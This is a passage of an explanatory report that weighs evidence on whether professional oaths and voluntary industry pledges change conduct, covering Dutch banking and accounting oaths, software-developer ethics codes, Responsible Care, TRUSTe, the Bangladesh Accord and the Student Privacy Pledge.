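Asking about the oath lowered the share of advisers who favoured the loan by 16.4 percentage points, but the share who recommended what was best for the customer hardly changed. Most of the advisers who stopped favouring the loan seem to have become neutral. Neither question had a significant effect on a finer measure, the loan rating minus the savings rating.

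The estimate of a 16.4-point fall is also imprecise. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of almost zero to about 33 points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study would need about 137 advisers per condition to detect a fall of that size reliably, twice as many as Weitzel and Kirchler had. Luck probably inflated this estimate, as it probably did for the best oath in the tax game.

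The experiment did not show that reminding advisers of the oath works better than reminding them of the customer. The results for the two questions differed by only six percentage points, or four advisers out of 67, which could easily be chance. This difference is too small to support Weitzel and Kirchler's conclusion that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests. They based that conclusion on the fact that only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect.

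Another possible explanation for the fall is that advisers were responding to the type of customer rather than to their own promise. A customer who asks about the oath sounds well informed, and perhaps likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler mention an earlier study by Oehler and Kohlert in which visitors who seemed to know more about finance received better advice. The visitors in Weitzel and Kirchler's study did not know its purpose, but they knew which question they had asked, and this could have affected their ratings.

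Most importantly, every adviser in the experiment had already sworn an oath to put the customer first, including the 46.3% who favoured the loan without a reminder. The study tests the effect of a customer mentioning the oath. It cannot show how often unsworn advisers would have pushed the loan.

### What regulators expected

Before they had the results, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 experts from Dutch regulators, ministries and other policy bodies to predict them, offering €25 for an accurate answer. They also asked 502 members of the Dutch working population.

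| | No reminder | Question about clients' interests | Question about the oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 63.1% | 41.8% | 36.9% |
| Working population | 45.0% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Actual advisers | 46.3% | 35.8% | 29.9% |

Weitzel and Kirchler conclude from these figures that experts were too pessimistic about ordinary advice and too optimistic about reminders, but the rows measure different things. The experts predicted the average ratings for the loan and the savings, so 63.1% is the share of experts who thought the loan would get the higher average, not the share of advisers they expected to favour it.

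The average ratings allow a fairer comparison. On a scale from −6 to +6, experts expected the question about the oath to move advice 1.52 points away from the loan, and the working population expected 0.57 points. The actual shift was 0.19 points. Both groups still overestimated the effect, so regulators who rely on their own sense of what an oath can do are likely to expect too much.

### The accountants' oath

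The study of accountants, unlike the study of bankers, included a comparison with people who never took an oath. The 2016 law was meant to improve Dutch auditing, but it required an oath from anyone with a professional accounting degree, including chief financial officers (CFOs). CFOs with other degrees did not have to take it. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Perez Cavazos and Caspar David Peter compared companies with each kind of CFO before and after the law, and summarised their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

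Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers score each company on how much its managers have distorted its profits, with a higher score meaning more distortion. The numbers here are invented.

| | Before the oath | After the oath | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO had to swear | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| CFO did not have to swear | 12 | 11 | −1 |

The estimated effect of the oath is −3 − (−1) = −2. The fall of 3 at companies with a sworn CFO overstates the effect, because the other companies also saw a fall of 1. After the oath, the gap between the two groups was 4, but a gap of 2 already existed before it.

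The antibiotic-poster trial used the same subtraction between randomly chosen groups, but the companies with an accountant as CFO were not chosen at random. The method therefore works only if, without the oath, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If accountants always report more carefully than other CFOs, that constant difference cancels out. But the result would be biased if something else made accountants more careful in 2016, such as public criticism of the profession or new training that didn't reach other CFOs.

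Heese and colleagues looked at two ways of managing earnings, which means steering reported profit towards a target. A CFO can choose aggressive accounting, for instance by assuming that nearly all customers will pay their bills. A company can also change what it does, by cutting maintenance or advertising to make this year's profit look better. Researchers cannot observe either directly, so they usually estimate what a similar company would normally report or spend and treat an unexplained gap as a sign of manipulation.

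Financial reporting improved significantly at companies whose CFO had to swear an oath, and both kinds of earnings management fell. The summary does not give the size of these changes, so it is evidence that the oath worked but not that it made a large difference to investors.

The tax game left open whether people who make a promise switch to another kind of misconduct. The CFOs did not replace aggressive accounting with cuts in maintenance, since both fell. Heese and colleagues take this as a sign that the CFOs followed the spirit of the rules as well as the letter.

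The study also checked companies whose chief executive was an accountant and found no effect. This makes it less likely that companies run by accountants were simply improving faster than others. But accountants in charge of the books could still have changed their behavior for some reason other than the oath. The study covers only the first three years, so the effect may have faded since.

The oath added no new duties or penalties, so fear of a new punishment cannot explain the improvement. But Dutch accountants were already subject to professional discipline by law, and the oath may have reminded them of it.

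### What bankers and customers thought of the oath

In March 2014, before the banker's oath covered all staff, Loonen and Rutgers surveyed 477 consumers and 329 bank employees who advised clients. The respondents expected little from the oath.

| Response | Bank employees | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that the oath would increase trust in the sector | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| Disagreed that it would improve bankers' behaviour | 61.1% | 35.9% |
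| Agreed that it would improve bankers' behaviour | 18.9% | 35.0% |

Loonen and Rutgers recruited people through a financial newspaper, an investment news site and two professional organizations, so the consumers probably knew more about finance than most. The survey also recorded expectations, which can be wrong. For example, an adviser who thinks the oath is a political gesture may still hesitate to push a loan when a customer asks about it.

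The survey is more useful for showing what the oath means to consumers and employees. When asked how to judge whether a bank focuses on its clients' interests, 20.8% of consumers and 4.0% of employees chose whether it avoids offering complex products, while 11.9% of consumers and 1.2% of employees chose whether it has the lowest costs. Transparent advice was popular with both groups. An adviser who openly explains an expensive loan could therefore believe she has kept her oath when her customer thinks she has broken it.

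People who had more faith in the oath also tended to think sanctions were important. Most respondents wanted bankers to swear before a representative of the financial regulator or the central bank, but the law has them swear before a senior colleague, who may have set their sales targets.

### The Hippocratic Oath

Doctors have the most famous professional oath, but the British surveys described earlier do not show whether it affects how they treat patients. Comparing doctors from schools with and without an oath would have the same weakness as the surveys of honor-code colleges. A better study would follow graduates of schools that introduced or dropped the oath and compare the change in their conduct with that among graduates of schools whose practice stayed the same.

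### What another occupation would need

An occupation that wanted to copy the Dutch oaths would first need to establish who belongs to it. Accountants have a degree and shared standards, but Loonen and Rutgers question whether bankers are a profession, since mortgage advisers, derivatives traders and marketers do different work. A licence or register would also let a government require the oath, and would give members something to lose if they broke it.

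For an oath to work, the people who take it must control the conduct it covers. A CFO is in charge of a company's accounts, but a branch adviser cannot decide which loans the bank sells or what targets it sets. Someone other than the employer must also be able to notice and report a breach, or the oath will mainly protect the employer.

Estate agents know things about a house that a buyer does not. A licensing authority could have them swear to tell every buyer about any serious defect they know of, and print that sentence on the form they hand out at each viewing. Unlike the banker's oath, this oath would cover one specific act, and agents would see the reminder when it matters. Trained visitors could then pose as buyers of houses with a known damp problem and record whether the agent mentioned it.

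To learn whether the oath itself worked, the authority should have a randomly chosen half of its agencies swear it this year and the rest a year later, and keep the form the same for everyone. If 46% of agents would hide the damp without the oath, the authority would need about 600 visits to each half to detect a fall to 38%, and more if agents in the same office behave alike.

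## Oaths and ethics codes for engineers and software developers

Canadian engineers have sworn an oath for a century, though no law requires it. After a half-built bridge near Quebec City collapsed in 1907, a Toronto professor named Haultain proposed a ceremony for new engineers and asked Rudyard Kipling to write its text. Each participant promises to uphold the profession's ethics and receives an iron ring. Six graduates took part in the first ceremony, in Montreal in 1925 (Engineers Canada, 2025). More than 500,000 people have taken part since, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *Iron Ring CU Student Briefing Spring 2026 Final* (2026).

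Engineers wear the ring on the little finger of their working hand. Like the hotel guests' lapel pins, it can remind them of the promise while they work, though nobody knows how long people keep noticing something they wear every day.

The ring is not a licence to practise, as Camp 6 of the Corporation of the Seven Wardens points out. Provincial and territorial regulators handle licences, so an engineer who breaks the promise risks losing their licence only if the act also breaks the regulator's rules.

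The American version, the Order of the Engineer, held its first ceremony in 1970. Its members wear a steel ring and promise to "participate in none but honest enterprises", but they pay no dues and attend no meetings. According to Larson's *An Unfamiliar Ring*, about 15,000 people join each year, out of more than 140,000 engineering graduates. These figures don't measure conduct. Both ceremonies are voluntary, so comparing the disciplinary records of engineers with and without a ring would not separate the effect of the oath from differences in who chooses to take it.

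### Codes and oaths for people who write software

Most software developers have no professional licence that could be revoked. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. It can expel members who break the code, but they can still write software. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues that AI developers, unlike doctors, have no general legal duty to put the interests of the people they serve first.

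Several people have proposed oaths for software developers. In one from 2004, reprinted in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), developers promise to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me", avoid whatever is "mischievous", keep everything they learn at work confidential, and devote themselves to the welfare of the project. A developer who discovered that her project was defrauding customers could not keep all of these promises.

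In 2018 the US National Academies published an oath for data scientists, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni adapted a modern medical oath for people who work on AI. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposed a full professional code modelled on medicine. No oath for AI developers seems to have caught on since. The record-setting Indian pledge of 2026 was for the general public.

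| | Who promises | Can breaking it cost a licence? | What the available figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ring | Canadian engineers who choose to | Not by itself | Participation |
| Order of the Engineer | US engineers who choose to | Not by itself | Participation |
| ACM code | ACM members | No, but they can lose their membership | Answers to hypothetical scenarios |
| Oaths for data scientists and AI developers | Anyone who wants to | No | Nothing, apparently |

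### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

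Everyone then answered 11 scenarios, most based on questions developers had posted online or on scandals in the news. In each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no significant difference to the answers to any scenario in either group. The table gives the results for the two scenarios that resembled famous cases, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

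| Choice | Group | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that cheats an official test | Students | 21% (7 of 34) | 17% (5 of 29) |
| | Professionals | 38% (21 of 56) | 43% (21 of 49) |
| Take company data home on a personal drive | Students | 3% (1 of 34) | 0% (0 of 29) |
| | Professionals | 11% (6 of 56) | 10% (5 of 49) |

The choices were hypothetical, and people usually answer such questions more ethically than they would act. Even so, two in five professionals said they would write the cheating software, so there was plenty of room for the ethics code to improve their answers.

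The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the professionals' answers about cheating software, a simple calculation puts the effect between a fall of about 13 percentage points and a rise of about 24. A fall of 13 points would match the effect of the best oath in the tax game, and detecting it reliably would take about 205 professionals per group. McNamara and colleagues also tested each scenario separately, so they could have missed a small shift across all 11.

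Nobody in the experiment swore to anything. One group read a general document, and the comparison group also read that ethics mattered. Peer and colleagues found that reading a pledge mostly had no effect, so the result is consistent with their work. The result is a good reason to doubt that a company can improve its software by circulating the ACM code, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a specific promise that developers make themselves.

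None of the 19 students who said a scenario reminded them of Volkswagen's emissions scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The students who made the connection may already have been more interested in ethics, or may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. But the Chinese exam study, which did randomize, also found that real cases of people who got caught reduced cheating, so this result deserves a proper test.

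### Later studies of developers

No one seems to have repeated the ACM experiment, but two teams have examined what developers produce instead of asking what they would do. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from their job applications. They reminded a random group of the engineers that algorithms can be biased. The reminder made that group's programs more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered, but it did little to stop the programs from systematically favouring some applicants over others. That bias came mainly from the data the engineers were given, which in most companies an individual engineer does not choose.

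Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to build a registration page. They told about half of them to store users' passwords securely. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 who got this instruction stored passwords securely at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 21 who didn't get it. Thirty freelancers later said they store passwords securely even if nobody asks, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code. A client's specific request therefore had a large effect, and developers' descriptions of their own standards were unreliable.

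The newest study, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes that teach ethics. They ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in their job search. Some had applied to companies linked to a practice that concerned them, such as military work. When the researchers gave examples, only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply.

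This does not show that ethics teaching fails, because almost everyone had received it and, as with the Dutch bankers, there was no untaught group for comparison. The students' reasons are more informative. Many said they badly needed a job, and some said the company would hire someone else.

### Promises not to build something

Some technologists have made narrower promises. In December 2016, after Donald Trump's election, more than 2,800 technology workers signed the Never Again pledge. They promised not to help the US government build databases that would target people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign if their employers forced them to take part. Many publicly listed their names and employers.

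In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, launched a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organizations had signed at the launch, including Google DeepMind and its founders.

Both pledges named a particular act, an approach supported by the evidence on wording, but it is hard to say whether anyone kept them. The government never announced a registry of Muslims, so signers may not have faced the choice they had in mind. It has bought software for tracking migrants, but an engineer who works on it could argue that it selects people by legal status rather than national origin.

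The weapons pledge has a similar gap, because a drone that waits for a soldier to press a button arguably falls outside it. Much military work is also secret, and the same image-recognition code can sort holiday photographs or find targets. According to a 2023 study by Widder and Nafus, cited by Abdalla and colleagues, engineers often feel that the harm happens too many steps away from their own part of a system to be their responsibility.

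Organizations are easier to track than individuals. Google, DeepMind's parent company, dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025, though this does not prove that DeepMind has built a weapon. Researchers could look up where the individual signers of the 2016 pledge now work, but job titles rarely show which projects people work on, and quiet refusals go unrecorded. Even if every signer kept the pledge, the pledge may not be the reason, because the people who signed could be those who would have acted that way anyway.

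A public list might still help by showing developers that colleagues share their worries. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 22% of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field as a whole was strongly concerned.

### When the employer decides

Critics of individual oaths argue that developers don't make the decisions that matter. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to build a product at all as a business decision made above the developer's level. For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked what they would do under pressure to build a feature that restricted people's freedoms. About 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the issue with someone senior. The sample was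 not random and the question was hypothetical, but fear of losing a job could well make the real share who would build it higher. In IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company says this fear has grown because people doubt they would find another job.

Defenders reply that an oath gives an employee grounds to refuse. "I have sworn not to do this" is easier to say to a manager than "I don't like this", and it shows that the objection isn't personal. Another executive told IT Brew that many companies will move a developer off a project if asked. That eases the developer's conscience, but the company can give the work to someone else.

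The Volkswagen case partly supports the critics. The company fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, a supervisor told staff to continue and not to get caught. One engineer, James Liang, went to prison. The scandal had cost the company about $30 billion by then, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution would cause 59 early deaths in the US.

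These engineers already had strong grounds to refuse because the software was illegal, so an oath to be honest would have added little. They needed somewhere outside the company to take their objection, and protection if they did.

Reporting also needs far fewer people than refusing does. To stop a project by refusing, nearly everyone who could do the work must refuse, but one person can expose it. Suppose 20 engineers know about a fraud and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

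1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If an oath raised each engineer's chance to 10%, the total would rise to 88%. The true figures would be lower because real colleagues fear the same boss and so don't act independently. But an oath that names an outside body and promises to report to it is more likely to matter than one that only forbids taking part.

Refusal can work when many people join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The employees acted without an oath, but they were numerous, hard to replace and able to find other work. The students who told Abdalla and colleagues that they would take almost any job had none of these advantages.

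### A trial with working developers

Researchers could test whether a promise changes what developers do by combining the undercover method of Naiakshina and colleagues with a decision that the ACM code covers. ACM's *Case Study* on deceptive design concludes that pages built to trick users into expensive options break several of the code's principles. Researchers could also easily check whether a finished page hides a charge.

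The trial would test whether a promise works better when keeping it costs developers nothing. It would need the cooperation of a website where companies hire freelance programmers. When developers renewed their profiles, the site would show all of them one rule: "Do not build a page that hides a price from customers." A random half would only read the rule, and the other half would also type a promise to keep it. The site would tell a random half of each group that it would pay them in full for any job they refused under the rule.

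A month later, a fictitious company would hire the developers to build a subscription page. Once they had accepted, it would ask them to put the monthly charge in pale grey text below the button. If it asked earlier, ethical refusals would be hard to tell apart from ordinary ones, since 211 of the 260 freelancers whom Naiakshina and colleagues approached did not take the job, mostly for ordinary reasons. Assessors who did not know what each developer had promised would then record who hid the charge, who objected first and who refused. The researchers would explain the study afterwards, pay everyone and never publish the pages.

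If 74% of developers who only read the rule hid the charge, detecting a fall to 60% among those who also promised would take about 176 people in each group. At the €200 that Naiakshina and colleagues paid each freelancer, the trial would cost about €70,000. Testing whether guaranteed pay strengthens the promise could take four times as many people. An employee who refuses may risk a salary, rather than just one small job, so a promise that failed with freelancers would be unlikely to work inside a company.

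## Judging an industry's voluntary pledge

A company can often replace an employee who refuses to build something, which is a reason to seek a pledge from the company itself. But a company lacks much of what makes people keep their word. In the Lyon experiment, even a private oath made advisors more honest, probably because they wanted to think well of themselves. A company has no such conscience. The executive who signs its pledge may leave before keeping it becomes expensive, and new owners may never have wanted it.

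Competition makes the promise even harder to keep, because a company that pays to keep it can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Companies also have reasons to sign that have little to do with keeping the promise, since signing can immediately attract customers or persuade a government to delay a law.

### Free riding and adverse selection

Suppose ten chemical companies share a bad reputation. Each can spend $3 million to cut its pollution. Every company that does so improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million, or $1 million to each of the ten. The table shows what one company ends up with.

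| | It cuts pollution | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine cut pollution | $7 million | $9 million |
| None of the others does | −$2 million | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the company is $2 million better off doing nothing. If all ten reason this way, they get nothing instead of $7 million each. Economists call this free riding. A company with a larger stake might act anyway. If it received $4 million of each $10 million, it would profit from a clean-up even if it acted alone. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that this gives large companies such as Du Pont a reason to join industry programmes.

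A joint pledge solves the problem only if companies keep it. If nobody checks, a company can sign and still save the $3 million.

The second problem is adverse selection, in which the least careful companies gain the most from signing. Suppose a privacy badge costs a website $10,000. A careful site that customers already trust would gain $8,000 in sales from the badge, and a careless one that they doubt would gain $30,000. If anyone can buy the badge, only the careless site will. If sites must first pass an inspection, and the careless one would have to spend $40,000 on improvements to pass, it would not buy the badge. Once customers learn that sites with the badge have passed an inspection, the badge may also become worth more than $10,000 to the careful site.

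Selection bias made virginity pledges look more effective than they were, but among companies it can make a useful pledge look bad.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

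The practices set out what companies should do but not how much they could pollute. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

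King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

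In 1990, companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, which is consistent with adverse selection. Members then improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that membership slowed it down.

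Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during those years. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's benefit.

A later study was less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so this is roughly four years' progress. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they relied partly on characteristics of a company's other plants, which might influence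 that choice but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. That assumption is open to doubt, since a company that runs its other plants badly may run this one badly too.

Responsible Care may have done more for safety. Its codes also covered accidents, and members' plants seem to have had fewer of them than comparable plants. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, so the owner is less tempted to leave prevention to others.

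From 2005, members needed certification from an outside body. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Perhaps a company can adopt every required procedure and still pollute as much as before.

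### Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was considering rules for online privacy. A group of companies preferred private certification and founded TRUSTe, which let approved websites display its seal. In 1999 the FTC endorsed this approach as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited about half a million popular websites. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

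| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests for trustworthiness. Giving a test email address to one certified site led to 485 emails a week from many different senders.

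BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more closely, seemed to do better. But only three of the sites it certified were bad, so their advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the websites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Edelman found that the membership seemed to get worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed the later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less careful sites exploited before customers noticed.

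TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both could be right, because certification might improve a careless site and still leave it worse than the average site that never applied. Edelman measured whether customers could rely on the seal, not whether it changed anyone's conduct. His test also covered more than TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how much email a site could send. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

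### A factory safety agreement with penalties

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. For years, clothing brands had published codes of conduct for their suppliers. After the collapse, more than 200 brands went further and signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

The brands agreed to let the Accord's engineers inspect their suppliers' factories and publish the results. They also had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable. If a brand broke these terms, the unions could take it to arbitration. The committee in charge had equal numbers of company and union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

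According to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), the engineers had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories by March 2018 and confirmed that 97,235 of them (74%) had been fixed. They had found 50 buildings so weak that workers had to leave temporarily, and the Accord had barred 96 factories from supplying its brands. But 1,247 factories were behind schedule.

The unions used the arbitration clause against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. IndustriALL, one of the unions, reported that after the claim one of that brand's suppliers raised its share of completed repairs from about 50% to more than 90% within a year, though many others were still near 50%.

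Counts of repairs don't show what would have happened without the Accord. In *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman (2020) compare garment workers in factories covered by the Accord or by the Alliance, a similar scheme run mainly by North American brands, with workers in factories covered by neither. They surveyed 1,500 workers in 2017, at home, where managers could not listen.

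| | Covered factories | Other factories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who said building safety had improved since Rana Plaza | 91.5% | 53.2% |
| Workers who received health and safety training | 90.1% | 59.8% |

Covered factories were much larger, and large factories tend to have better conditions anyway. But the gap in building safety was 29 percentage points among small factories and 33 among larger ones. The survey can't show that the binding terms caused the gap, because most workers in covered factories were under both schemes, and the Alliance had no binding terms with unions. The factories also differed in the customers they supplied.

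The pressure after the disaster seems to have had uneven effects. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, examined all the reforms together and found that working conditions improved but women's wages rose only briefly.

The Accord's results look better than Responsible Care's, but the two had different tasks. A missing fire door is easy to see and a factory can fix it once, whereas a chemical plant has to control its pollution every day. The Accord also had about $11 million a year to spend, and it followed a recent disaster that no brand wanted to repeat. Its successor is still running, and International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists 248 brands and 1,766 factories at the end of September 2026, with average progress on repairs of 81%.

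### The Student Privacy Pledge

When a school uses an online learning service, the company that runs it may receive personal information about every pupil. In 2014, many US states had no detailed law on what such companies could do with that information. That year, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and the Software and Information Industry Association launched the Student Privacy Pledge.

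The pledge had a dozen commitments about how companies collect, keep, use and share students' personal information. A 2020 revision extended it to more kinds of data and added a commitment to build privacy and security into products (Mollenkamp, 2025, *Edtech’s ‘Privacy Pledge’ Is Going Away*). Nearly 500 companies signed over ten years.

Signing was voluntary, but a company that signed took on a legal risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) describes the commitments as enforceable by the FTC and state attorneys general, on the reasoning that a company deceives its customers if it publicly claims to keep the pledge while breaking it. Such a pledge is easier to enforce than a vague statement of values because a regulator can compare what the company did with what it promised.

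A regulator still has to find out that a company has broken its pledge. In August 2022, about eight years after the Student Privacy Pledge launched, Illuminate Education became the first company removed from the list of signers, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). It had suffered a data breach that affected schools across the country. The organizers reviewed the facts, removed the company and referred it to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*.

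In early 2025 PowerSchool confirmed that someone had stolen students' and teachers' information from its system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge* says the pledge's organizers removed the company after trying several times to get more information from it.

In both cases the organizers acted after a breach became public, while the Accord's engineers looked for hazards before anyone was hurt. Reacting to breaches is also a poor way to find broken promises. Hackers sometimes get into careful companies, and a company that quietly misuses pupils' data may never appear in the news.

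Critics also objected to the pledge's wording. In 2016, EFF, a digital-rights group, praised the attempt to create industry norms but argued that loopholes kept the pledge from protecting students. Ferrari (2021), in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, made the same complaint about the revised version and said it gave schools and parents false assurance. If that is right, a company could have kept every commitment and still done things that parents thought the pledge ruled out.

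The organizers retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. By then more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws, many of which went further than the pledge. John Verdi of the Future of Privacy Forum told Mollenkamp that the pledge had served its purpose and was not designed for the problems AI presents.

GoGuardian, which sells software for monitoring students, told Mollenkamp that it would keep following the requirements, which it called standard practice in the industry. The pledge may have created that norm, but it is equally possible that it only required what most companies already did. To find out, someone would need to have tested the products of signers and non-signers before and after the signers joined, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites.

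### A trial run for law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as a way to test rules before making them compulsory. An industry can agree on a pledge faster than 40 legislatures can pass laws, and lawmakers can then copy what worked. The Future of Privacy Forum says that the state laws contain many of the pledge's principles. The laws also apply to companies that never signed, which addresses free riding and adverse selection. This is a good argument for pledges as a first step, although the same public worry about student data may have produced both the pledge and the laws.

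Critics argue that companies often make pledges to avoid regulation. TRUSTe's founders wanted to avoid FTC rules, and the chemical association behind Responsible Care was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. EFF helped found TRUSTe, but in 1999 it told the FTC that it was time to move away from relying strictly on self-regulation.

A pledge may need the threat of a law to work. Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. King and Lenox cite the US nuclear industry's own safety institute, which twice passed its findings on a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

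If lawmakers drop a bill because an industry has signed a pledge, they also remove the industry's main reason to keep the pledge. They could instead postpone the bill to a fixed date and say in advance what results would make it unnecessary.

A pledge can also be useful where a law exists but the state does not enforce it, as in Bangladesh. The brands and unions extended the Accord in 2018 partly because the government could not yet inspect all the factories itself, and they aimed to hand the work over to a national regulator.

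### Questions to ask of a company pledge

Suppose a company that makes a homework app announces that it is "committed to protecting every learner's privacy". A school could ask six questions about this promise. The same questions apply to pledges in other industries, including AI. The last column shows how the company could improve its answers.

| Question | A case that shows why it matters | What the company could promise |
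|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Chemical companies could meet a pollution code by saving paper. | "We will delete pupils' records after they leave the school." |
| Is it dated? | Members of Responsible Care set their own pace. | "We will do so within 60 days, starting on 1 September 2027." |
| Is it measurable? | Emissions reports let researchers test whether members improved. | "Each year we will publish how many records we kept too long." |
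| Does an outsider check it? | TRUSTe relied mostly on websites' own assessments. | "An auditor chosen by schools will search our database and publish the results." |
| Is it costly to break? | Two clothing brands settled after unions went to arbitration. | "We will refund a year's fees to any school whose records we kept too long." |
| Is it hard to withdraw quietly? | The Student Privacy Pledge's organizers planned to keep the list of signers online for only three months after it ended. | "We will give schools a year's notice of any change, and the old promise will still cover data we already hold." |

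The answers matter more together than separately. Responsible Care added outside certification in 2005 with no clear benefit, perhaps because its codes still set no limits on pollution. The Student Privacy Pledge carried a legal penalty, but no inspectors looked for breaches. The Accord required specific repairs by set deadlines, published its inspections and provided for arbitration, but most of its factories were still late.

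A pledge that does well on all six questions will probably attract fewer companies. BBBOnLine issued only 631 of its stricter privacy seals before closing the programme to new applicants. Two months before the Accord expired, brands representing about 55% of its members had signed the renewal. A long list of signers may therefore mean that a pledge requires little. A school choosing between two homework apps would learn more from one audited promise than from a badge that nearly 500 companies could display.

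## Checking AI companies against their voluntary commitments

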